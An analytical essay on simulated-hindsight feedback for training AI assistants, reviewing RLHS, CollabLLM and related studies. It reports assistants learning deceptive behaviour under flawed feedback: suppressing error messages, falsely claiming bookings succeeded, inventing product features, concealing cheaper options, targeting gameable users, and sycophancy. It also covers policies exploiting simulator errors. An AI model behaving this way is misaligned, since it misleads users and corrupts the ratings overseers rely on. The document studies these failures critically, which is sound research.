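# Whether simulator-based feedback fixes evaluator error or moves it

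## Why replace a rater's forecast with a simulated outcome?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's judgements of their answers. People mostly give these judgements straight after reading the answer, which works when the answer can be checked. When the answer is advice, they have to predict how it will turn out. Simulator-based feedback is a proposed remedy. A language model, the simulator, describes what would probably happen if the user acted on the advice, and the evaluator (the person or model that gives the feedback) reads that description before rating. It is an open question whether this removes the evaluator's error or replaces it with the simulator's.

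### The forecast inside a rating

Standard RLHF has three steps (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). First, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that predicts those picks and so can score any new answer. Finally, they adjust the assistant, called the "policy", so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

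The usual assumption about the comparisons is that a human evaluator, or rater, prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R(a) - R(b))\big)$$

where $R$ is how good the rater takes each answer to be, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the rater picks the answer they think better. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of zero gives a coin toss and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means running this backwards, from recorded choices to an estimate of $R$. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly, but that does nothing about mistakes in the comparisons.

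Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that rater feedback works well where a rater can judge success on the spot, such as whether code runs or an explanation is clear. But the value of advice lies mostly in what the user goes on to do. To rate "take the job in Leeds" above "stay where you are", a rater has to guess whether the user will take the job and then how the job will go. The rater records only which answer is better, so both guesses affect the rating but neither is recorded.

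Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, the paper that introduced hindsight simulation as a training method, write the forecast down. In slightly simplified notation, what a rater reports is

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[\,EU(s, z)\,\big]$$

Here $z$ is the person's state of mind after the conversation, $b$ is what they then believe about the state of the world, and $EU$ is the utility they can expect from then on. The policy's output shapes $z$, so the policy can earn a higher rating by leaving the user either better off or more optimistic, and training does not distinguish between these. Raising the rating the second way, by changing the evaluator's forecast, is called *influence*.

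In foresight feedback, the evaluator bases the rating on their own forecast, $b$. In hindsight feedback, the evaluator gives the rating after seeing the real consequences, which replace $b$. Simulated hindsight replaces $b$ with a sample from the simulator.

There is decent evidence that people's ratings of advice diverge from its effects. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering model higher on quality and trust and said they were more likely to return to it, although it left them less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about. People also act on AI advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a personal matter, 75% reported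 following its advice, but there was no lasting gain in well-being.

### Three sources of evaluator error

A bad forecast is only one reason a rating may be unreliable. Evaluators may also fail to see what the assistant did, or may not have decided what they want.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is the standard treatment of what the evaluator can't see. In its example, an assistant installs software on a user's machine, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can run an install command in a way that suppresses error messages. If the install then fails, the log shows nothing, just as if the assistant had never tried. An evaluator who rarely suspects suppression will usually assume that it never tried, so RLHF will teach the assistant to suppress errors. The paper calls the evaluator's limited view partial observability, and proves a general result for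 cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. A policy that is optimal by the ratings but not in truth must show at least one of two faults when compared with a truly optimal policy that the ratings do not favour. The first is deceptive inflation, where the evaluator overestimates its results by more than the other policy's and scores it higher. The second is overjustification, where the policy gives up real performance to correct an evaluator who would otherwise underrate it, for instance by printing long logs that nobody wants to read.

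Better forecasting would do little for that evaluator, because the install has already failed and the evaluator needs to see the suppressed error. Liang and colleagues likewise distinguish Lang's problem from their own, which they call human misprediction.

A rater can read every word of a conversation about a career change, know everything the assistant knew, and still be wrong about the next two years. Developers could wait and ask again later, but they seldom do. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes current training as still heavily reliant on in-the-moment ratings. It adds that long-term outcomes are hard to attribute to a particular model behaviour, since so much else happens in a person's life. Anderson and colleagues write that delayed outcomes give a sparse and noisy training signal, so optimisation follows whatever dense signal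 is available. Letting volunteers live through bad advice to collect data also raises ethical problems. Real hindsight is therefore scarce, which is the main reason to simulate it.

Unsettled values are the third source of error. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from feedback data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then, on some trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials, and some went on to justify the choice they had not made. The swap was hard to notice because the two answers were no longer side by side, so some of these failures may reflect poor memory for dull text. Still, people with firm preferences should have noticed more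 often. The assistant itself can also change people's preferences, which is the subject of *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

Simulation is meant to address raters' limited foresight. It may also expose a hidden action if the consequences reveal it, or give an undecided rater something more concrete to react to. But a rater who doesn't know whether they value security over adventure won't reliably find out from a simulated account of a new job.

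### What happened when developers optimised for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals. Other language models played the users and simulated their approval, which is not the same as simulating hindsight. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was falsely reporting successful bookings. When the researchers added a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false reports stopped, but the assistant began talking users out of the trip instead. In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful habits, and the assistant learned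 to identify those users and behave normally with the rest.

The booking case is another example of partial observability. The "action-advice" setting that Williams and colleagues used is closer to the subject of this report. A simulated user wondered whether to try, say, smoking, then acted, and gave the later ratings only after that, so the feedback did reflect a consequence. But the researchers had set up the users to enjoy the harmful action, and the policy learned to leave out the drawbacks and push people towards it. Showing users an outcome before they rate helps only if it is the right outcome and covers a long enough period. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic, and they wrote the users' instructions so that the feedback could be gamed. Their experiments therefore show what happens when a policy is optimised for flawed approval, but not how common flawed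 approval is.

Months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which together with other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Offline tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the user data, then began a full rollback on 28 April. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

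That is a company's early diagnosis of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effects of several changes or isolate bad forecasting. Some users may have known the praise was empty and clicked thumbs-up because they enjoyed it. The diagnosis does establish that a large developer trained on immediate approval and got a worse assistant, and that its test results looked good right up to the release.

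### The 8K television

In an example from Liang and colleagues, a shopper asks a store's chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the listings. Option A costs \$1,860 and Option C costs \$1,438, and both are 8K. Option B costs \$1,010, but its listing gives no resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B and described it as 8K.

Liang and colleagues score the real result, which they call the true utility, as 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the shopper buys a set that fails the requirement. Any other purchase scores the lowest qualifying price divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A about 0.77. A shopper who rates the chat on the spot doesn't know the real result. They asked for a cheap 8K set and believe they have found one, so they give top marks.

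Simulated hindsight puts two steps between the answer and the rating. The simulator needs a user model to predict what the person does after reading the answer, and a world model to predict what happens as a result.

| Step | In the television case | Whose error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The policy recommends B and calls it 8K | The policy's: nothing in the listing supports the claim |
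| Simulated decision | The user model has the shopper buy B | The user model's: a real shopper might check elsewhere first |
| Simulated result | The world model reports that the set is not 8K | The world model's: it may get the resolution wrong |
| Rating | The evaluator reads the chat and the result, and marks the answer down | The evaluator's: they may misread the result or weigh it badly |

Errors early in the chain limit what the later steps can catch. Suppose the user model is too wary and never buys on a chatbot's word. Then the false claim about B goes unpenalized, because the simulated shopper never buys the television and discovers the problem. The world model can also introduce errors. The listing for B doesn't mention 8K, so the world model has to infer whether B supports it. If it wrongly supplies an 8K picture, the evaluator sees a false success, an outcome simulated as good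 that would be bad in reality, and rewards the invented claim. The opposite mistake, a false failure, would punish a sound recommendation.

Even a perfectly accurate simulation can leave out information the evaluator needs. If the shopper had bought A, the simulated outcome would correctly show an 8K set, and the shopper might be delighted. But they would not learn that C would have saved them \$422 unless the simulation also covered the options they passed over.

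Foresight feedback involves the same two middle steps, but the rater does them mentally, usually without noticing, and leaves no record. In the main training runs by Liang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B served as both the world model and the stand-in for the human rater, so a single blind spot could affect both the simulated outcome and its rating.

### Relief from forecasting, or a second forecaster

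Liang and colleagues say that simulating outcomes relieves evaluators "of the burden of foresight". People judge a described result with more confidence than a future they have to imagine, and imagining that future is especially hard for a shopper who has just heard a sales pitch. On this view, the simulator only has to do better than a forecast that the policy could easily have distorted. Liang and colleagues also argue that the policy cannot benefit from the simulator's inaccuracies, provided the policy's output cannot affect them. The models they trained on simulated outcomes did better on true utility than models trained on immediate ratings.

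A sceptic could reply that a simulated outcome is still a forecast. An early version of *RLHS* (2025) describes the method as working "despite lacking any privileged information on real outcomes". The paper presents this as a strength, which it is if the aim is only to stop the AI from influencing the rater's forecast. But the rater is then judging a prediction written up as an event. Someone who would hesitate over their own guess about a career change may readily accept a vivid description of the first year in the new job. Individual raters also make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel, whereas one simulator used for every comparison can make the same mistake throughout the training data.

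I would not lean hard on that last contrast.

Raters can also err in the same direction, as they did when they favored flattery in the GPT-4o trial, and Wu's swapped choices suggest that such errors are not easy to spot. The information available to the simulator matters more. A simulator with access to the television's full specification could report its resolution. No such specification exists for the person deciding about Leeds, so the simulator's output would be a guess, as the rater's forecast was.

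## What happened when models were trained on simulated outcomes?

The version of *RLHS* published in July 2026 covers advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In all three, assistants trained on simulated hindsight served users better than those trained on immediate ratings. The implications for harder advice, such as whether to take a job in Leeds, depend on how the simulator determined what would happen.

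### A shop with hidden listings

Every item in the simulated shop has a price and eight attributes. For a television these include resolution, refresh rate and whether it plays 3D films. Each attribute is listed as present, absent or unspecified, which gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible listings per product. The chatbot sees the listings of the three items on offer. The shopper never sees the attributes, and in some scenarios doesn't see the prices either. Each shopper has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also want the cheapest item that meets it.

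The other two settings reuse this template. An Italian restaurant has a price band and eight attributes, such as its pizza style and wine list. A data science course has attributes such as its feedback policy and how long students keep access, but none for whether it leads to a job. So the new settings cover more topics, but the advice still concerns facts that already exist when the user asks.

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the chatbots. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper. *RLHS* describes how one training comparison came about:

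1. The simulated shopper talks to the chatbots of two different stores.
2. After each conversation the shopper chooses to buy option A, B or C, or nothing. The 70B model first reasons in writing, and the researchers then take the choice to which it assigns the highest probability.
3. In the hindsight condition, a world model reports how the purchase turned out. In the immediate condition this step is missing.
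4. The shopper says which store gave the better service.

Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each chatbot, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They then tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further scenarios. Generating the comparisons took more than two days, which was sometimes longer than the training.

In one such pair, a shopper needs a cordless vacuum cleaner. The first store's chatbot says none of its three models is cordless, and the second store's chatbot says two of its models are. Without hindsight, the shopper will probably prefer the second store whether or not its claim is true.

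Liang and colleagues used two levels of hindsight. With *partial hindsight*, the evaluator learns about the item the shopper bought. With *oracle hindsight*, it gets all the outcome information, including how the other items would have served the shopper. Most of the results use partial hindsight, which is more realistic because people rarely find out about the options they turned down.

### Satisfaction and utility came apart

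The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. Satisfaction is the simulated shopper's rating on a five-point scale, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. True utility is the score from the television example, which also runs from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | World model | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
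| PPO | Partial hindsight | The chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses a reward model to score new answers as the chatbot produces them. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the chatbot directly on a fixed set of comparisons between answers.

When models were trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. By the end of the PPO run, the average rating was equivalent to 4.9 out of 5, but average utility was −0.71. A shopper's utility is negative only if they buy something that lacks the one feature they require, which scores −1, so at least 71% of the test shoppers must have done so, and most of them were still very satisfied.

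Hindsight feedback reversed the damage from immediate feedback for both PPO and DPO, and the paper shows the same pattern for Llama-3-8B. It also reversed the damage for SimPO, a relative of DPO, where partial hindsight gave a utility of 0.16. Immediate feedback did significantly more damage with PPO than with DPO, as one would expect if the feedback was wrong and PPO followed it further. With hindsight, PPO and DPO performed equally well.

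A utility of 0.18 is still modest. A chatbot that persuaded every shopper not to buy would score 0, so discouraging purchases could alone account for 0.71 of the 0.89 points that PPO gained from hindsight. Only the remaining 0.18 required leading shoppers to items that suited them. The best possible average is below 1 because in some scenarios no option qualifies, but these chatbots probably fell well short of it. Satisfaction and utility moved together even more closely with oracle hindsight.

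Some of the earlier satisfaction rested on false claims, so its fall from 0.97 to 0.41 is not necessarily a bad result. Customers who want an 8K television will be disappointed to be told truthfully that the shop has none. The fall would still matter commercially, because a company that watched only its satisfaction scores would conclude that hindsight training had made its chatbot much worse.

### A weaker simulator did nearly as well

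Liang and colleagues tested whether a worse simulator produces a worse policy, as it should if simulated hindsight simply passes on the simulator's mistakes. They replaced the 70B world model with Llama-2-7B, the same model they were training as the chatbot, and note that it simulated outcomes less accurately. With PPO, utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

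Even that small loss may be noise. *RLHS* reports margins of ±0.041 and ±0.025 for the two figures. If these are standard errors, as their size suggests, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.06.

This is the paper's best direct evidence that a simulator can be imperfect and still useful. However, only the world model changed. The 70B model still decided what the shopper bought and judged the stores, and a weaker user model or evaluator might have done more harm. The table that reports the result also gives no error rate for either world model, so it is hard to say how much inaccuracy the method tolerated, such as whether the simulator misreported one television in twenty or one in three. The difficulty of the simulator's task also depends on what information it was given.

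### Did the world model know the answer?

A world model could have produced its outcomes by reading the item's true listing and reporting whether the required feature was there, or by guessing from the product type and price. *RLHS* describes the method as lacking privileged information on real outcomes, which suggests guessing, but the rest of the design suggests that the model read the listing.

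The pseudocode in the later version of *RLHS* samples a state of the world before the chatbot answers, and the hindsight step rolls that same state forward. In a shop, the state includes what the items are like, so on this description the simulated outcome starts from the true listing. The formal definition in the January 2025 version goes further and has hindsight come from "actual world rollouts". The distinction between partial and oracle hindsight is also consistent with this, because the paper describes partial hindsight as lacking observations of the items the shopper did not buy, which implies that it includes observations of the one they did.

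The results themselves are stronger evidence. The researchers drew the attributes of each item separately, with no stated link to its price, so a world model without the listing would have had almost no way to infer them. Liang and colleagues also recommend leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that the chatbot can't sway it. Without the conversation or the listing, the simulated result for a given television would be the same whether or not the chatbot had described the television truthfully. Such feedback could teach a chatbot to encourage or discourage purchases, but not to tell the truth about a particular item.

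Yet the trained chatbots became more accurate about particular items. When a shopper asked for the cheapest television that plays 3D films, the Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a \$953 set whose listing did not mention 3D. The one trained on partial hindsight told the shopper that this set's 3D capability was "not specified" and recommended the cheaper of the two sets that qualified, which cost \$1,475.

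So the world model almost certainly read the listing, which made its task closer to lookup than to forecasting, except when it had to fill in details the listing left out. This makes the weaker simulator's good results much less surprising, because a 7B model can usually find "8K resolution" in a short product description. The ablation shows that the method tolerates some misreading, but it shows little about what happens when the simulator has to forecast, as it would for the job in Leeds.

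It also leaves two possible explanations for the main result. Evaluators may have improved because they no longer had to forecast, or because the simulated outcome revealed a fact about the television that the shopper in the immediate condition never saw. If the second explanation is right, the shop is a case of partial observability, like the suppressed error message that Lang and colleagues studied, and a simpler remedy would be to show evaluators the listing before they give a rating. Testing evaluators who see the listing but no simulation would distinguish the two explanations, but the main comparisons set hindsight against a shopper who sees only the conversation.

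Liang and colleagues discuss this objection in an appendix. They point out that users of commercial chatbots usually cannot see the hidden prompt or the data behind an answer, and that evaluators who can see everything may still miss what follows from it. Their example is a user who asks for code to fit a curve to some data. One program's curve passes through every point and another's misses a few. A hurried evaluator prefers the perfect fit without noticing that it will do badly on new data, but would notice if someone ran both programs on new data first.

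That is a good argument for hindsight, but the program's performance on new data is measured, so nobody has to imagine it. The example supports simulation where the simulator can find the outcome by running something or looking it up. The shop experiment supports roughly the same conclusion.

### The dishwasher that nobody mentioned

Partial hindsight produced a characteristic failure. *RLHS* illustrates it with a shopper who wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but can't see the prices. Option A costs \$950 and option B \$770, and both have adjustable racks. Option C costs \$584, and its listing doesn't mention the racks.

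The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the shopper that A and C both had adjustable racks and that C was cheaper. The shopper bought C. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight recommended A, saying it was the only option that met the requirement. The shopper bought A, and said they had no information about B or C.

Liang and colleagues describe the hindsight-trained chatbot as withholding information. It withheld the prices of B and C, but it also made a false statement, since B meets the requirement and costs \$180 less. By the paper's measure, the purchase scores $770/950 \approx 0.81$, which is decent and much better than a dishwasher with fixed racks would score. This is probably why partial hindsight did not prevent the behaviour.

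This problem arises even when the simulator is accurate because, as with the \$1,860 television, the outcome of the purchase alone leaves out the cheaper option. Such feedback doesn't penalize a chatbot for hiding that option, and may reward it if a shopper with one clear recommendation is more likely to buy and be content. Liang and colleagues likewise conclude that partial hindsight might still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices or deceive shoppers about them.

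Oracle hindsight closes this gap by showing the evaluator how B would have turned out. A simulation could do this better than real hindsight, since a real shopper who is happy with a \$950 dishwasher may never look up the other one. Oracle hindsight is easy to provide in the shop because all three listings exist. For a career decision, the simulator would have to describe both the user's life in Leeds and the life they would have had by staying.

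### Two hundred real shoppers

All the results so far come from a simulated shopper, played by Llama-3.1-70B both in training and when generating feedback. A chatbot might have learned to suit that specific model. To check, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. They used ten scenarios from the test set and two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and one on partial hindsight. In each scenario, ten people used one version and ten used the other.

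Participants received a requirement and chose questions about the feature or the price from a short menu. They read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance, bought an item or left, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

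| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the most informative. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one gave false information in 80% of the scenarios and the other in none. Among users of the misleading chatbot, these early ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase served them. Regardless of the simulator's merits, this is good evidence of the problem it is meant to solve, which is that people who rated on the spot could not tell good advice from bad.

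The study also shows that what the chatbot learned from simulated shoppers and outcomes carried over to real people. This transfer could easily have failed, and its success is the main reason to take the method seriously.

The very small p-values that Liang and colleagues report (about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for true utility) probably overstate the certainty. They correspond to 100 independent participants per chatbot, but the ten people in each group read the same prepared replies, so the study is in some ways closer to a comparison of ten scenarios. Even with ten scenarios, the effect on honesty looks real. If false information appeared in eight of ten scenarios for one chatbot and none of ten for the other, the probability of such a split by chance would be about 1 in 1,400 under an exact test.

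The outcomes in this study were hypothetical and immediate. Participants did not spend their own money or live with the television. Liang and colleagues call the second rating a measure of long-term satisfaction, but participants gave it in the same online session, after learning a fact about the product. Because that fact came from the listing, the study tested the chatbots trained on simulated outcomes against correct hindsight. It did not test whether people rate well after reading a simulated outcome that may be wrong, as human evaluators would have to do if a company used the method with real raters.

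### Ten scenarios to check the simulated shopper

In a separate study, Liang and colleagues compared the simulated shopper with people more directly. They took ten scenarios from the training data and had 30 participants judge each one. Participants read the conversations with both stores, chose what to buy and picked the store they preferred. The majority's choice of store matched the 70B model's in all ten scenarios, and the model's purchases matched people's with 95% accuracy.

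Ten matches out of ten don't establish that the true rate of agreement is close to 100%. A rate of 74% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. Majority voting also hides disagreement, because a store that 16 of 30 people preferred counts the same as one that all 30 preferred. For a method that trains on individual choices, it would help to know which case was typical.

The check also covers only part of the simulator. It concerns what shoppers buy and which store they like, so it bears on the user model and on the 70B model as a stand-in evaluator, but not on the world model. In the sample screen that the paper reproduces, participants see the conversations and their purchases but no outcome, which suggests that the check measures immediate preferences. The evidence that language models imitate people faithfully across a wider range of situations is weaker.

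### Effects outside the shop

Training on shopping conversations also changed the models' scores on general tests of truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, training on hindsight feedback raised accuracy, while training on immediate feedback lowered it. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect made-up information in a text. Its accuracy on the question-answering part was 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after training on hindsight feedback. On summaries, the figures were 0.58, 0.51 and 0.60.

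Immediate feedback seems to have hurt more here than hindsight helped. Hindsight raised the score only from 0.57 to 0.58, while immediate feedback lowered it to 0.50, about what random guessing would score on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. The safest reading is that rewarding a chatbot for inventing product features can damage its truthfulness elsewhere, and that hindsight avoids this. The largest gain was on a test of judgements about privacy, where the correlation between the model's judgements and people's rose from 0.615 to 0.664. It is not obvious why training a model to sell televisions honestly would improve its judgements about privacy.

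These benchmarks have known answers, so scoring them doesn't depend on the simulator that supplied the training signal. But they test whether a model recognises true statements, not whether its advice benefits the person who follows it.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Another method simulates a much nearer future. *CollabLLM* (Shirley Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) starts from the complaint that assistants answer too soon. Someone who asks for help with an article on optimism may get a full draft, when a question about tone and audience would have saved three rounds of corrections. Rating replies one at a time encourages this, because a full draft looks more helpful than a question.

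CollabLLM scores a reply by what happens in the conversation afterwards. For each candidate reply, a language model that plays the user continues the exchange with the assistant for a few turns, several times over. The researchers score each resulting conversation for whether it reached the user's goal, how much text it cost the user and how engaging it was. The reply's reward is the average,

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \text{simulated continuations of } m}\big[\,R(\text{conversation so far},\, m,\, f \mid g)\,\big]$$

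where $m$ is the reply, $f$ a simulated continuation and $g$ the user's goal. A clarifying question earns nothing by itself, but it scores well if the drafts that follow it are better.

Wu, Galley and colleagues trained assistants for writing documents, coding and mathematics. In simulated conversations, their models did 18.5% better on the tasks than the baselines, on average, and language models judging the exchanges rated them 46.3% higher for interactivity. In a study that then tested the approach with 201 real users, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%.

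The time saved is valuable evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the assistant. A charming assistant could raise satisfaction without helping, but charm alone would be unlikely to make people finish sooner. With the 200 shoppers, this makes two cases in which real users did better with an assistant trained against a simulated user.

CollabLLM relies mostly on its user model and very little on its world model. Its simulator is given a person's goal and has to predict what that person will type over the next few turns. As with the shop, the researchers had a correct answer on file. They could compare the result with a reference article, run the code against tests or check the answer to the mathematics problem. The training did not depend on whether anyone read the finished article, or on what happened to its writer as a result.

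## Are simulator errors harmless if the trained model cannot influence them?

In the shop experiment, the weaker world model simulated outcomes less accurately than the stronger one, but the chatbot trained with it was nearly as useful. *RLHS* gives a reason to expect similar results in other settings. It argues that even if the world model has inaccuracies, "these are independent of the outputs presented to the user", so the policy has no incentive to distort them. If that made simulator errors harmless, developers could use simulated hindsight without first building an accurate simulator, and simulation would remove the evaluator's error.

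### The argument in symbols

The person's state of mind $z$ appears twice in the foresight value given earlier, $\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s, z)]$. It determines what the person does next, through the expected utility $EU$, and what state of the world $s$ they think they are in, through the belief $b$. A chatbot that calls television B an 8K set changes both, so the shopper buys B and expects an 8K picture.

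The hindsight value replaces the person's belief with the simulator's:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[\,EU(s, z)\,\big]$$

Here $w$ is the information the world model has, and $P$ is its distribution over states of the world. Now $z$ enters only through what the person does. The chatbot can still affect whether the shopper buys B, as any useful adviser must, but it can't affect which television comes out of the box. This is why the world model's prompt must exclude the conversation.

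Suppose one in ten televisions with a listing like B's turns out to be 8K, and that buying B scores 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't. The true value of buying B is then $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, against 0 for buying nothing. A shopper who has heard a good sales pitch may be 95% sure that B is 8K, which gives a foresight value of 0.9, and a better pitch would raise it further. If the probability comes from a world model instead and is 30%, the value is −0.4 however good the pitch was. This is 0.4 too high but still below 0, so the chatbot still learns to steer people away from B.

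The argument works in this case partly because the world model's error was too small to change the sign of the simulated value of buying B. If the model had estimated the probability at 70%, that value would have been +0.4, and training would have rewarded every conversation that ended in a sale.

### What the theorem covers

The formal result in *RLHS* concerns how far ahead the evaluator looks. A simulation has to stop somewhere, and whatever happens afterwards goes unrated. If each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, then stopping after $N$ steps changes the comparison between two policies by at most

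$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the whole future is worth at most 10. Stopping after 10 steps can shift the comparison by up to 3.1, and stopping after 50 steps by less than 0.05. Theorem 1 puts this margin into the standard formula for an evaluator's choices and shows that an evaluator who sees enough steps chooses almost as they would if they had seen the whole future.

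The proof is short and sound, since it only sums the tail of a series. But the bound has no term for the difference between a simulated step and a real one. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the employer in Leeds will thrive, extending the simulation from two years to ten reduces the error from stopping early but leaves the wrong prediction in place for eight more years.

*RLHS* explains in a footnote why no such term appears. For convenience, Liang and colleagues assume that the human and the AI share one world model, an account of how each state leads to the next, and differ only in their beliefs about the current state. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the current state can include anything unknown, such as whether the employer is about to lose its main client. All of the simulator's error is then in $P$, which the theorem doesn't compare with the truth. Even for a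 simulator with errors, the theory supports the claim that hindsight separates the rating from the forecast that the policy could influence.

### Where the output still gets in

The independence claim covers the world model but not the user model. The user model has to read the trained model's output, so its errors depend on that output. Advice affects the outcome only through what the person does, so a user model that ignored the advice would produce the same result for good and bad advice.

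Suppose an assistant recommends the job in Leeds and mentions in its ninth paragraph that the contract has a repayment clause. A simulated user who reads every word will check the clause, but many real users will have stopped reading before they reach it. Training could then favour answers that put the risks where only the simulated user finds them. There was little opportunity for this in the shop, because the simulated shopper had only four options and mostly chose as people did.

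The evaluator also reads the policy's output. In *RLHS*, the sample prompt for the 70B evaluator contains the full conversations with both stores. A policy could still earn better feedback by being charming, or by preparing the evaluator for a bad outcome. If the chatbot said that manufacturers sometimes change their panels without notice, an evaluator may blame the manufacturer when the television turns out not to be 8K.

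Developers could show the evaluator the outcome alone, but a lie that happened to turn out well would then earn full marks.

The trained model can also influence the world model in a less obvious way, through the description of the user's action. In the shop, the world model needs only the fact that the shopper bought B, which includes none of the sales pitch. But career advice can lead to an action like "moves to Leeds after negotiating a four-day week, as the assistant suggested". The assistant has in effect written part of that description, and the world model needs it to predict what happens next. The more open-ended the advice, the harder it is to keep the assistant's output out of the world model's input.

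### Errors the policy does not have to cause

Even if developers closed all of these routes, so that nothing the policy wrote could change the simulator's predictions, the policy could still benefit from the simulator's errors.

Influence raises a rating by changing the evaluator's forecast, whereas *exploitation* raises it by producing more of the outputs that a fixed evaluator or simulator already overrates. The chatbot can exploit the world model that gave B a 70% chance of being 8K. It only has to sell more Bs, and doesn't need to change the 70%. Similarly, if a simulator learned about relocation mostly from cheerful accounts, a policy trained against it will recommend moving too often. Exploitation doesn't require a plan, because training makes any output that scores above average more likely.

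So the policy has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, as Liang and colleagues say, but it has every incentive to find them.

This is easy to miss because "independent" can mean two things. In *RLHS*, it means that the output's wording does not affect the error. In the statistical results that do show errors to be harmless, it means that the error is unrelated to how good the output really is. A simulator that describes every move as a success meets the *RLHS* condition but fails the statistical one, because its error is largest for the people who would be most unhappy in Leeds.

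### Small errors everywhere and small errors on average

One guarantee needs no independence of either kind. Write $V(y)$ for the true value of an output $y$ and $\hat{V}(y)$ for its simulated value, and suppose the two never differ by more than $e$ for any output. Let $\hat{y}$ be the output with the highest simulated value and $y^*$ the one that is really best. Then

$$V(\hat{y}) \;\ge\; \hat{V}(\hat{y}) - e \;\ge\; \hat{V}(y^*) - e \;\ge\; V(y^*) - 2e$$

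The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat{y}$ scored at least as high as $y^*$. Choosing by simulation therefore loses at most $2e$. It loses exactly $2e$ when the simulator overrates the chosen output by $e$ and underrates the best one by $e$.

The proof works equally well for a human rater, however gullible, who is never wrong by more than $e$. The guarantee depends only on the largest error, so it is useful only if every error is small. On the shop's scale from −1 to 1, if a simulator were always within 0.05, the loss would be at most 0.1. A single complete false success, with a true value of −1 and a simulated value of +1, raises $e$ to 2. The maximum loss under the guarantee is then 4, which rules out nothing because the scale is only 2 wide.

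Developers can't check every output, so in practice they measure average error, which gives no comparable protection. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies, of which 999 have true values of 0.8 or less and are simulated perfectly. The last reply has a true value of −1, but the simulator gives it +1. The mean error is $2/1000 = 0.002$, which would look very good in validation. But the bad reply has the highest score, so it is chosen. If the best of the other replies is worth 0.8, this choice loses 1.8 in true value.

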